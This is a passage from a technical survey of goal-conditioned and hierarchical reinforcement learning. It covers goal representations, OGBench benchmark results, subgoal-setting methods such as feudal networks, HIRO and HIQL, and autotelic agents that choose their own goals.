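Under a second theorem, irrelevant detail does not change a goal's dual representation if each possible observation can come from only one underlying state and success depends on that state, not on the details of the image. For example, two photographs of the robot in cell 4 under different lighting have the same dual representation, because the robot needs the same number of steps to reach the situation in either photograph.

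Park and colleagues tested the idea on Lights Out boards with 20 and 24 buttons, describing both the current board and the goal by their exact distances from 64 random boards. An agent that received these distances learned faster and reached more goals than one that received the raw button states. Because the distances replaced the button states for both the current board and the goal, the experiment can't show which of the two descriptions helped.

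In larger problems nobody can compute the distances exactly. Park and colleagues therefore use the factorised design of Schaul and colleagues, training a value function as the dot product of a state embedding and a goal embedding. They then give the goal embedding to a separately trained policy.

### The OGBench benchmark

Researchers now compare many of these methods on *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated tasks for offline goal-conditioned learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything out during training. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets. Agents steer a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid through mazes, dribble a ball, move objects with a robot arm, solve Lights Out by physically pressing buttons, or draw pictures. Each task has five test goals, and the score is the average percentage of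 attempts that succeed.

The datasets test different abilities. Some maze datasets contain long walks between random places. Others contain only walks of at most four cells, so an agent may have to combine up to eight of them to reach a test goal. Many tasks also have a version in which the agent sees only small images. In the image mazes, the designers coloured the floor so the agent could tell where it was.

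One maze tests methods when outcomes depend on luck. It is the same size as the "large" maze, but it contains black holes that send the agent to a randomly chosen exit, and one of the exits is a dead end. When the agent was a simple point and the training data were recordings of long walks, quasimetric learning succeeded in 86% of attempts in the ordinary large maze and 4% in this one. It assumes that an action always has the same result from a given state, so it treats a lucky jump as a reliable shortcut, much as relabelling did with the chute in the corridor. A simpler method, goal-conditioned implicit value learning (GCIVL), scored 45% in both mazes. It learns a value function from the recordings and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to better states.

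Park and colleagues tested their learned dual representation on 20 of the benchmark's tasks. On the 13 tasks without images, the GCIVL learner averaged 41% success with the dual representation and 34% with raw goals. Success rose most for moving a single cube, from 52% to 89%, but fell from 47% to 31% for dribbling a ball. With images, the dual representation matched or beat the alternatives on five of seven tasks. It scored 0% on the other two, both Lights Out tasks, where raw images had scored 22% and 65%. The network probably failed there because it processed the goal image separately from the current one. GCIVL with raw images also fell to 0% when the researchers separated the two images.

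The scores below come from *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the method GITA. Both GITA and HIQL choose subgoals on the way to the final goal.

| Task | Contrastive | Quasimetric | HIQL | GITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, long walks | 27 | 68 | 46 | 80 |
| Ant, large maze, long walks | 83 | 75 | 91 | 91 |
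| Ant, giant maze, short walks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 38 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long walks | 3 | 1 | 12 | 89 |
| Ant, giant maze, long walks, images | 47 | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

No method is best everywhere. On the two-cube task, a goal-conditioned form of Q-learning without subgoals scored 40%, well above all four.

Long mazes are difficult partly because discounting shrinks the differences in value between distant states. If each step earns −1, a state d steps from the goal has the value −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), and moving one step closer improves it by γᵈ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99, that improvement is 0.91 at a distance of 10 steps but only 0.00004 at 1,000 steps, where the value is close to −100. A network's ordinary errors are much larger than that, so comparing its estimates can't show which state is closer. GITA's value function can count several steps as one. Grouping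 many steps restores the difference between distant states but makes nearby ones harder to distinguish, so Dutenhefner and colleagues give the network the number of steps per group as an input and combine the results for different numbers.

Jeon and Lee reduce the errors by learning short distances first. Their program repeatedly splits a recorded walk in half, then works from the shortest stretches to the longest, estimating the value of each stretch as the product of the values of its halves. Multiplying these values is the same as adding distances. A second update combines stretches from different walks to find shorter routes. On five of the benchmark's hardest tasks, the method averaged 64%, compared with 55% for the best earlier method, 17% for contrastive learning and 1% for quasimetric learning. When they trained on long stretches before short ones, success in the giant humanoid maze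 fell from 93% to 18%. Like quasimetric learning, the method assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

### Very deep networks

The networks in these methods usually have about two to five layers. Wang and colleagues made the networks in contrastive reinforcement learning much deeper. Their agents explored simulated environments from scratch, without demonstrations. The score was the number of time steps out of 1,000 that an agent spent near its goal. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to 64 raised the score from 308 to 762 for a robot arm pushing an object, from 61 to 441 for an ant in a big maze, and from 13 to 649 for a humanoid.

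The improvement often came in jumps. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze, the 256-layer version learned to vault over a wall in its way. Performance in that maze was still improving when the two networks that compute the score had 1,024 layers. The policy had only 512 because its training became unstable at the full depth. Training this version took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for the 4-layer version.

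Some of the improvement came from better distance estimates. In one maze, the ant had to start by moving away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer network gave high scores to places a short straight-line distance from the goal, including places on the wrong side of the wall. The scores from a 64-layer network were highest at the goal and declined with distance along the actual path.

Deeper networks also explored better. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when the third network was shallow. Greater depth therefore helps only if the agent has visited enough of the environment.

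Greater depth brought little or no benefit to standard value-learning algorithms, with or without hindsight relabelling, and the results with quasimetric networks were mixed. Contrastive learning also gained little from depth when the data were fixed. In two of three OGBench tests, success dropped sharply as depth increased from 4 to 64 layers. The experiments deepened the whole system, so they don't show how much a better goal embedding contributed.

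### Do better distances lead to better control?

Learned distances are approximate, and an agent might do much better with exact ones. In a maze, a program can compute the exact distances from each landmark by searching outwards over a grid of cells. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned dual representation with these distances and kept everything else the same. The distances are exact between cells but ignore the posture of the ant or humanoid.

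Exact distances were compared with learned representations in nine tests on OGBench mazes, five using GCIVL and four using contrastive learning. Six tests showed no clear difference. Exact distances raised the success rate by 6.4 percentage points for the humanoid with GCIVL, and by 19.5 points for the point agent in the medium maze with contrastive learning. In that maze with GCIVL, the learned representation did better by 8.2 points. Across the five GCIVL tasks, the average success rate was 48% with exact distances and 51% with learned representations.

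The learned distances might already have been good enough, so Sakib and colleagues went on to damage the exact ones. They added random noise either to all the distances or only to the largest quarter, and kept the noise fixed throughout training. To measure the damage, they estimated the distance from each state s to the goal by way of the best landmark:

d̂(s, g) = min over i of [d(aᵢ, s) + φᵢ(g)]

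where aᵢ is a landmark and φᵢ(g) is the goal's recorded distance from it. For the code (3, 1) and a robot in cell 1, the two candidates are 0 + 3 and 4 + 1, so the estimate is 3, which is correct. They then checked how well the estimates ranked pairs of states by their true distance.

In the large ant maze, they tested four noise levels for each kind of damage and each learning method. None of the 16 settings changed average success by more than 7.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically clear. With the most noise on the largest distances, the estimates tended to rank distant goals in reverse order, but success fell by only 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with contrastive learning. They then gave each cell a list of random numbers that contained no information about distance. GCIVL scored 32% with these random numbers, 30% with exact distances and 32% with the learned representation.

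These results rule out a large effect in that maze but not a small one, since many of the margins of error were around ten percentage points. An exception was the point in the large maze with contrastive learning, where success fell from 43% with exact distances to between 15% and 32% with damaged ones. Sakib and colleagues draw no conclusion from this drop because results varied widely between training runs and each damaged version had only two runs.

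Adding the same random numbers to the ant's observations, as a code for its own current cell, more than doubled its success with GCIVL, to about 71%. A code made of exact distances helped slightly less. Both codes require a map of the maze, so Sakib and colleagues also tried one that doesn't. They added 256 sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates, at random frequencies, to the observations. With the learned goal representation, this raised success in the large ant maze from 32% to 84% and roughly doubled it for the humanoid in the medium maze. A wider policy network made no difference, and simply rescaling the coordinates cut success to 7%. The added numbers make positions easier to tell apart, but it is still unclear exactly why this helps so much.

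The 84% is a large gain for GCIVL, but contrastive learning already scored about 82% on this task without the new position code, and HIQL scores 91%. With the position code but raw goals, GCIVL scored 71%, so the learned goal representation added another 13 points.

In these mazes, the policy seems to have used the goal code mainly as a label for a place. A random label is still a goal representation, since an engineer can look up which cell it stands for and swap it for another. The policy may have used the code this way partly because, in most of the experiments, the network simply joined the state and the goal into one list. The quality of the goal representation mattered a great deal when Sakib and colleagues instead used cross-attention, which lets the current state determine how much weight each landmark gets. With that design, exact distances scored 63% and learned ones 36%.

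All the tests used fixed data and mazes in which the agent receives its own coordinates and those of the goal. With images, the agent must first work out which place the goal image shows, so a good representation may help more. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the dual representation raised the success rate in the large ant maze with images from 26% to 40%. Robot-arm tasks may differ too, because no single pair of coordinates describes the arm and the objects it moves. Cross-attention did worse than the ordinary design on one such task and no better on another.

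The recorded walks also went to random places throughout the mazes, so training probably included the codes for most cells. If a cell never appeared in training, its random code would give the policy no information, but its distances from familiar landmarks might still indicate which way to go.

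## Setting subgoals for lower levels of an agent

In the longest mazes, a policy may need hundreds of correct steps in a row to reach its goal. Some agents divide this work between two or more levels. An upper level picks subgoals on the way to the final goal, and a lower level chooses the actions that reach them. The General Problem Solver also used subgoals, but it took them from a handwritten table of differences, whereas most later agents learn which subgoals to set.

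### Why distant goals are hard

Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, analyse a robot in a long corridor, T cells from its goal. The true value of a cell is minus the number of steps to the goal, and the learned value contains a random error whose typical size is a fraction σ of the true value. To choose a step, the robot compares its estimates for the two neighbouring cells. Their true values always differ by 2, but the errors grow with distance, so the probability of a wrong step is

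Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ = 0.1, the robot goes the wrong way 8% of the time when the goal is 10 cells away and 44% of the time when it is 100 cells away.

Suppose an upper level first compares two subgoals, 10 cells to the left and 10 to the right, and a lower level then picks a step towards the better one. For a goal 100 cells away, each level has an 8% chance of error, so the chance that either errs is at most 16%. With subgoals only one cell away, the bound rises back to 44%. The calculation assumes that errors in neighbouring cells are independent, which may not hold for a neural network that gives similar answers for similar states.

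The errors also build up during learning. Q-learning corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next state, so an error near the goal spreads to earlier states. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans et al., 2025) tested this on chains of up to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions was correct and the other sent the agent back to the start. In a deep Q-network, the errors grew with distance from the goal. Updating each estimate from the state 64 steps later made the errors much smaller, while a larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

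### Managers that set tasks

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes a hierarchy of Q-learners built to find a goal in a 32 by 32 maze. The maze is divided into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on. Managers at the middle levels can give five commands: go north, south, east or west to the next region, or search for the goal inside the current one. Each command becomes part of the state of the sub-manager below, which issues a more detailed command. At the lowest level, the commands are single steps.

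Under a rule called reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out a command, whether or not this serves the manager's own goal. Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor has to reach cell 5, but an untrained manager sends it to cell 2. The sub-manager earns its reward in cell 2 and would earn nothing for going to cell 5 instead. The lower levels can therefore learn to move around before the upper levels have learned where to send them. Under a second rule, information hiding, a manager gets the robot's location only at the scale of its own commands, and a sub-manager isn't told what command its manager received.

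The feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first because it wasted many steps on impossible commands, such as searching for the goal in the wrong region. Later it learned much faster. The pattern was similar after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, since the system already had the skills to travel between regions. They did little to tune either learner, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

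The design also has drawbacks. Sub-managers have to learn every task their manager might set, including useless ones, and the boundaries between regions make some routes longer than necessary. More seriously, a coarse location can leave out details that affect what happens next, which may make the task impossible for the upper levels to solve.

### Landmarks and options

Kaelbling used a hierarchy to shrink DG-learning's distance table. The designer chooses some cells as landmarks, and every cell belongs to the region of its nearest landmark. The agent learns distances only to cells in its own region and to neighbouring landmarks. A shortest-path algorithm then combines the distances between landmarks into longer routes. On a grid of 1,000 cells with four actions, 50 landmarks with six neighbours each would reduce the table from 4 million entries to about 120,000.

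If the goal is in another region, the agent takes the best step towards the next landmark on the route. It chooses again after every step and switches to a new landmark as soon as it enters a new region, so it rarely reaches a landmark. Kaelbling considered this safer, when actions are unreliable, than the feudal method of handing control to a lower level until that level finishes.

She compared the two versions in a grid where moves often took the agent to the wrong cell and the goal moved whenever the agent reached it. The hierarchical version reached goals at a higher rate early on and ran more than three times as fast. By the end of 20,000 steps, its rate was slightly lower, partly because its routes bent towards landmarks. Randomly generated sets of landmarks gave similar results.

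In 1999, Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced options, which are courses of action that an agent can select like single actions. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes an option as having three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

An option doesn't have to contain a goal. "Step right, and stop with probability one third after each step" is a stored routine, since no state counts as success. "Step right until you are in cell 5" is goal-achieving in McFarland's sense, because its termination condition detects arrival. But if an engineer changed the 5 to a 2, a robot in cell 4 would still step right, away from the new goal. An option represents its goal explicitly only if its policy uses the same stored condition to choose actions, as a goal-conditioned policy does. One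 such policy can supply an option for every goal it has learned to reach.

### Subgoals as directions

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the feudal tables with two neural networks, a manager and a worker. The manager turns the screen of a video game into an embedding s and outputs a direction g in the space of embeddings. The worker chooses the actions, using the screen and the manager's recent directions. Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained the two together to increase the score, but then nothing would have made g stand for a direction. They trained the manager separately with the update

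∇gₜ = Aₜ ∇cos(sₜ₊ₖ − sₜ, gₜ)

where ∇ denotes the gradient used to adjust the manager's weights. Aₜ is the amount by which the return exceeded the manager's estimate, k is 10 steps, and cos is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. If the embedding moved in some direction and the return was better than expected, the update turns the subgoal towards that direction. If the return was worse, it turns the subgoal away.

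The worker's extra reward is the average of

cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ)

over the last k steps, so it measures how well recent movements matched the directions set at the time. The worker also receives the game's own rewards, which breaks the rule of reward hiding. A version without them did worse.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly traps in which the player has to fetch a key before opening a door. FeUdal Networks solved the first room within 200 million steps and went on to score up to 2,600 points. A network of about the same size without a hierarchy took over 300 million steps to solve that room, which earned it 400 points, and made no further progress until about 900 million. On Frostbite, the best hierarchical agent scored seven times as much as the others. The network without a hierarchy scored higher on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. On Seaquest and Breakout, it did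 best with a setting that favoured immediate rewards, which suggests that looking far ahead was less useful in those games.

### Subgoals as states

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler kind of subgoal. In their method, HIRO, the manager asks for a change in the agent's observed state, such as "two cells to the right". The worker's reward is

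r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

which rises to 0 as the new state approaches the requested one. After each step, the program subtracts the movement already made from the subgoal, so the target stays in place. For example, a robot in cell 2 with the subgoal +2 has +1 left after stepping right, and its reward for that step is −1.

The manager learns from stored experience, which goes out of date as the worker improves. Suppose the manager once set the subgoal +2 and an untrained worker moved one cell to the left. A trained worker would move right, so this record would now mislead the manager about what +2 achieves. HIRO replaces the old subgoal with the candidate g̃ that gives the highest value of

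−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is a recorded action and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose. In the example, −1 would fit better than +2. The program compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred and eight random variations on that change.

Hindsight relabelling would instead use the state actually reached as the subgoal. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares this with HIRO's method in a U-shaped ant maze and reports that both speed up learning, but HIRO's method works better.

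Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated ant. After 10 million training steps, HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task that required pushing a block out of the way, and 66% at one that required pushing a block into a chasm to form a bridge. A single policy made almost no progress. Their re-creation of FeUdal Networks scored 0 on all three tasks, and so did a version of HIRO that differed only in using learned embeddings instead of raw states. Nachum and colleagues attribute HIRO's advantage to the useful reward that raw states give the worker from the start. This is plausible for an ant with a few known joint positions, but the test doesn't show that raw states would work for video games, where the observation is an image.

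Relabelling mattered most on the two tasks with blocks, and HIRO still did quite well on the others without it. Training the worker first and then freezing it avoids outdated records altogether. This helped on a simple apple-gathering task but hurt on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to learn new movements as the ant reached new places.

### Subgoals from one value function

HIQL, short for hierarchical implicit Q-learning, learns from recorded episodes. It first trains a single value function V(s, g) to lower the average of

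|τ − 1(x < 0)| x², where x = r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g)

The term 1(x < 0) is 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too high, so V moves towards the value of the better recorded outcomes. The manager then learns to imitate the states that recorded agents reached k steps later, and the worker learns to imitate their actions. Training raises the averages of

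exp(β[V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g)]) log π(sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ, g)

for the manager, and

exp(β[V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ)]) log π(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ)

for the worker. The first factor in each line gives more weight to examples that made more progress, and β sets how strongly. In practice, the manager outputs an embedding of the subgoal, taken from an inner layer of the value network, so it doesn't have to generate a whole image.

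In a large ant maze, HIQL succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 51% for a similar method without subgoals. In an even larger maze, the figures were 53% and 22%. Only the worker has to be trained on data that includes actions. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from three quarters of the episodes, success in the first maze was still 89%, but it fell to 38% in the larger one. The value function is trained as if outcomes were predictable, so it overrates lucky ones.

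### Planning the subgoals

An agent can also find subgoals by searching through states it remembers. Search on the Replay Buffer, which Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine introduced in 2019, builds a graph of stored observations and links those that are close together according to a learned distance. A shortest-path search then finds a chain of observations from the current state to the goal, and a goal-conditioned policy takes the next one as its subgoal. If the robot remembers cells 1, 3 and 5 and uses only links of up to two steps, it will travel from 1 to 5 by way of 3. Unlike Kaelbling's landmarks, the points in this graph come from experience. However, a shortest-path search favours links whose length the learned distance underestimates, so one false link across a wall can spoil many routes.

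Lyu and colleagues used a symbolic planner to set subgoals. For the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote a logical description with six locations and rules for moving between them, with and without the key. Each step of a plan, such as going from the middle platform to the lower right ladder, becomes an option. The option can start when the screen matches the description before the step, and it ends when the screen matches the description after it. Handwritten image-recognition code checks for these matches, and deep Q-learning finds the actions that complete the step. If an option succeeds in fewer than 90% of its last 100 attempts, it receives a penalty of 100, which leads the planner to search for another route.

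The agent reached the full 400 points for the room after about 1.5 million samples. An earlier method with human-designed subgoals, hDQN, did not do so reliably within 2.5 million. The agent learned 10 of the 13 possible options and used seven in its final plan. FeUdal Networks needed far more experience to solve this room, but they learned without a description of it.

The goal of SDRL's planner is to find a plan with a higher estimated reward than the last one, rather than to reach a particular state. In a taxi simulation, Lyu and colleagues gradually lowered the reward for delivering a passenger until it was better to collect only a coupon. SDRL changed its plan, while a similar system with the fixed goal of delivering the passenger did not.

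*Empowering Generalization for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Planning* (Yang, Das and colleagues, 2025) replaces the handwritten link between images and symbols with a learned one. Its system, PEARL, first trains an encoder and decoder on 500,000 game images, with extra guidance from a list of symbolic statements. People still write the planning rules. The Fast Downward planner produces a plan, the decoder turns the effects of the plan's first action into a subgoal, and a single network learns to reach all the subgoals.

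In the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, PEARL reached an average reward of 800 in about 20,000 episodes, ahead of hDQN and another planner-based method. It still worked when an object changed colour. When the key moved, training the old policy further was faster than starting again. These are small changes within one game, so they don't show that the learned link would carry over to a different game.

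### When subgoals help

The clearest evidence on long tasks comes from a 2025 study by Park, Frans and colleagues, who tested four standard methods on four of the hardest tasks in OGBench: a giant humanoid maze, moving eight cubes with a robot arm, and Lights Out with 20 and 24 buttons. Even with a billion recorded steps per environment, no method could solve all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, were not enough either.

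Park and colleagues then tried two remedies separately. Updating values several steps at a time helped on many tasks, although the policy had no subgoals. Adding subgoals to an imitation policy helped on a different set of tasks, including the cubes, where the version without subgoals had scored zero. Their method SHARSA combines both remedies. It generates several subgoals like those in the recordings and picks the one with the highest learned value. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered them all. The researchers also removed difficulties such as interpreting images, so these results concern long sequences of decisions more than robotics in general.

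HIQL's mixed results fit this account, because it uses subgoals to choose actions but still learns its values one step at a time. In the comparison by Dutenhefner and colleagues, it matched GITA in the large ant maze but did much worse in the giant humanoid maze, where GITA could also group time steps in its value function. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that HIQL still struggles with long, complex tasks.

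Shortening the problem can discard information that matters later. SHARSA assumes the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible within each short stretch. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, without suitable assumptions, training on short stretches may not preserve the best long-term behaviour. For example, a detour to fetch a key looks like wasted time in any stretch that ends before the locked door.

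### How subgoals fail

A learned manager can propose a state that the agent can't reach. For example, if half the recorded routes pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, a network that averages them will put the subgoal inside the pillar. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes permanently infeasible targets from temporarily infeasible ones, such as a locked room before the robot finds the key. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate network to recognise and reject infeasible targets, which reduced misguided behaviour and improved performance in several kinds of agents.

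A subgoal can also be reachable but out of the way. *NFTR* (2026) measures the extra distance through a subgoal w as

Δ = max(0, d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g))

and gives less weight in training to subgoals with a large Δ. On the way from cell 2 to cell 5, Δ is 0 for cell 4 and 2 for cell 1.

Subgoals that are too easy leave the hard part of the problem to the manager. One method compared with HIQL used the next state as the subgoal. For distant goals in unfamiliar mazes, it chose the correct action 47% of the time, about the same as a policy without subgoals, versus 60% for HIQL. *Navigation with QPHIL* (2024) notes that HIQL's performance depends on choosing the right number of steps between subgoals. Options learned purely from the task reward can fail in a related way. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, they tend to collapse into either a single option that does the whole task or a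 new option at every step.

A worker may also ignore its subgoals, particularly if it can get the task reward without them. FeUdal Networks guard against this by multiplying the worker's output by a transformed version of the subgoal. The transformation has no constant term, so the worker can't learn to replace the subgoal with a fixed signal. The subgoal therefore affects the worker's actions, but the worker may still not move in the direction the subgoal specifies.

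Vezhnevets and colleagues therefore recorded subgoals from games of Seaquest and held one at a time fixed for a whole episode. With one subgoal, the submarine swam up for air, and with others it stayed in different parts of the sea. The worker's behaviour changed with its subgoal, as the third corridor test requires, although the researchers judged the match between the two by looking at where the submarine went. The manager itself learned from the game score, so giving it a different goal would require a new reward and more training. HIQL's manager instead takes the final goal as an input.

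## Agents that generate their own goals

The agents described so far receive their final goal from outside, even if they choose their own subgoals. Researchers in developmental robotics, a field that models how infants learn, wanted robots to learn skills without an assigned task. In their approach, the robot picks a goal, tries to reach it, stores the outcome and starts again. Colas and colleagues call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

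Autotelic agents set their own goals, unlike agents that explore because they are rewarded for surprise. Suppose the floor of cell 3 in the corridor is slippery. A robot rewarded for wrong predictions could keep returning there because it can't predict whether it will slip. This robot needs a model that makes predictions, but it doesn't need a goal. An autotelic robot might instead choose the goal "the parcel lies in cell 4" and reward itself for getting the parcel there, or for getting better at it.

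*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2012) gives a practical reason for robots to explore by choosing goals. A robot with many joints can produce the same effect in many ways. If it explores by trying different movements, it may learn ten ways to push a ball forward, when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful. Choosing goals directs the search towards different effects.

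### The exploration loop

Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a general version of the loop:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. Choose a goal.
3. Use past attempts to find a movement that should achieve it, usually with some random variation.
4. Carry out the movement and record the outcome.
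5. Score the outcome against the goal, and measure how interesting the goal was, for example by how much the score has improved.
6. Store the attempt and update both the policy and the rule for choosing goals.

An attempt that misses its goal can still help with other goals, as in hindsight relabelling. A second, slower learner can train a more precise policy on records of the same attempts.

### Where the goals come from

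Forestier and colleagues tested the loop on a real humanoid torso with one working arm. The robot chose 32 numbers that determined a five-second arm movement. It could reach two joysticks, one of which controlled a second robot that could hit a ball. The ball's movements produced light and sound.

The designers made a separate goal space for each of 15 objects, including the robot's hand. Each goal was a five-second path for that object. Eight of the objects were distractions that the robot could not affect, but it had to discover this for itself. To pursue a goal, the robot looked up the past movement whose outcome in a similar situation was closest to the goal, and usually varied it slightly.

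Each run lasted 5,000 attempts, or about ten hours. Robots that chose among all the goal spaces explored far more outcomes than one that moved at random, and only they discovered the light and sound. Robots that practised only goals for the ball did no better than random movement, because they had not learned to reach the joysticks. Easier goals led to harder ones. When the robot aimed to move its hand, it touched the nearer joystick in about 10% of attempts but almost never touched the farther one. When it aimed to move the nearer joystick, it touched the farther one in about 5% of attempts. When it aimed to move the farther joystick, it set the second robot in motion in about 15%.

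These goal spaces depend on a perception system that tracks each object. An agent that sees only images can learn its goal space instead. In 2018, Ashvin Nair and colleagues trained a network to compress camera images into embeddings and reconstruct the images from them. Their robot drew random embeddings as goals and earned more reward as the embedding of its current image got closer to the goal. With this method, nobody has to specify object positions by hand, but the embedding may reflect visual differences more than what the robot can change.

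### Which goal to try next

The simplest rule picks goals at random. Other rules favour goals of intermediate difficulty, rarely visited states or goals on which the agent is making the most progress. In this example, the robot has tried four goals 20 times each:

| Goal | Successes in first 10 attempts | Successes in last 10 attempts | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in cell 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
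| Parcel in cell 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Tossed coin shows heads | 6 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Parcel in cell 9, which doesn't exist | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that looks for a success rate near 50% would choose the coin, although practice can't improve the robot's tossing. Baranes and Oudeyer measure progress instead:

interest = |sum of earlier scores − sum of later scores| / number of attempts

If success scores 0 and failure scores −1, the parcel's interest is |−7 − (−4)| / 20 = 0.15. The coin also has some interest, but only from chance variation, which tends to shrink over longer periods. The formula uses the absolute value of the change, so a robot also returns to goals it has become worse at, perhaps because a joint has broken.

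Their program divides a continuous goal space into regions and calculates the interest of each. In 70% of cases, it selects a region with probability proportional to its interest minus the lowest interest of any region, then draws a random goal from it. In 20%, it draws a goal from the whole space. In the remaining 10%, it selects a region by interest and sets a goal close to the one the robot handled worst there. If the four goals above stood for regions of equal size, the program would choose the parcel region 65% of the time.

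Baranes and Oudeyer tested the rule on a simulated arm with 15 joints, whose goals were positions for its tip. When the arm could reach most of the positions, it learned to reach test positions better by setting goals than by making random joint movements, and choosing goals by progress worked better than choosing them at random. When the goal space was 100 times larger than the reachable area, only the progress rule led to efficient learning, because random selection mostly produced impossible goals. In spaces 400 and 900 times larger, even the progress rule did worse than random movement. They concluded that a person still had to set at least approximate limits on the goal space.

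In the joystick experiment, however, the robot explored about as well when it chose goals at random as when it chose them by progress. With only three runs per method, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Random choice was also less wasteful there, because almost half of the goal spaces belonged to objects the robot could move.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups similar game screens into cells and keeps an archive of the cells it has reached. It repeatedly picks a cell from the archive, favouring those with few visits, returns to it and explores from there. Every cell in the archive is reachable, so the program doesn't waste attempts on impossible goals. The original version could return to a cell by loading a saved game, in which case the cell was only a starting point for exploration and no policy had to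 pursue it. A later version used a goal-conditioned policy to return, which made the cell a goal in the full sense.

### How the agent judges success

Most of these robots measure success using a distance measure that the designers chose. Even a simple one can affect which goals look interesting. In the arm experiment, Baranes and Oudeyer divided the remaining distance to the goal by the starting distance and made the result negative. An arm that starts 10 units away and stops 5 units short gets the same score, −0.5, as one that starts 2 units away and stops 1 unit short. Without this division, distant goals would tend to show larger changes in score.

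A goal can also combine several measurements. Forestier and colleagues describe a wheeled robot that scores itself on how closely a ball's movement matches a target, how far it stays from the walls and how little energy it uses. The robot can create new goals by changing the target and the weight of each measurement, but it can't invent a new measurement.

### Deriving goals from a reward

Rolf and Asada take the opposite route. Their Latent Goal Analysis starts with a reward and works out which goals could explain it. It extends their formula for the control of movement by deriving the goal from the situation, or context, c:

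r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

The function h turns the context into a goal, and f turns the action a into an outcome in the same space as the goal. The other two terms cover whatever depends on the context alone or the action alone.

Rolf and Asada prove that this form can approximate any continuous reward function as closely as desired. Expanding the square shows why:

r(c, a) = 2h(c)·f(a) − ‖h(c)‖² − ‖f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

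The extra terms can cancel the two squared lengths, so h and f only have to reproduce how context and action jointly affect the reward, which they can always do with enough dimensions.

The proof also covers arbitrary rewards, so the method could produce "goals" that perfectly fit even a table of contexts and actions filled with random rewards. The goals are also not unique. For example, a goal of 2, an outcome of 3, and extra terms of 4 and 9 give a reward of −1 + 4 + 9 = 12. A goal of 4, an outcome of 1.5, and extra terms of 16 and 2.25 give the same reward, −6.25 + 16 + 2.25 = 12. The outcome misses the goal by 1 in the first case and by 2.5 in the second, so the reward alone doesn't determine how close the agent came to its goal. Rolf and Asada narrow the choice by keeping only the dimensions that matter most to the reward and making the extra terms as small as possible. The resulting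 goals must then be tested to see whether they are useful.

One test used records of about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page. The context was a set of 116 facts about the visitor, the action was one of 49 news teasers, and a click earned the reward. Without goal dimensions, the method could only favour popular articles, and it achieved an estimated 2.06 times the click rate of random selection. This rose above 2.25 with five goal dimensions and above 2.3 with more. A standard method needed eight dimensions to pass 2.15. The derived goals therefore summarised visitors' interests compactly, but most of the advantage over chance came from popularity. Yahoo had anonymised the data, so nobody could check what the goals meant.

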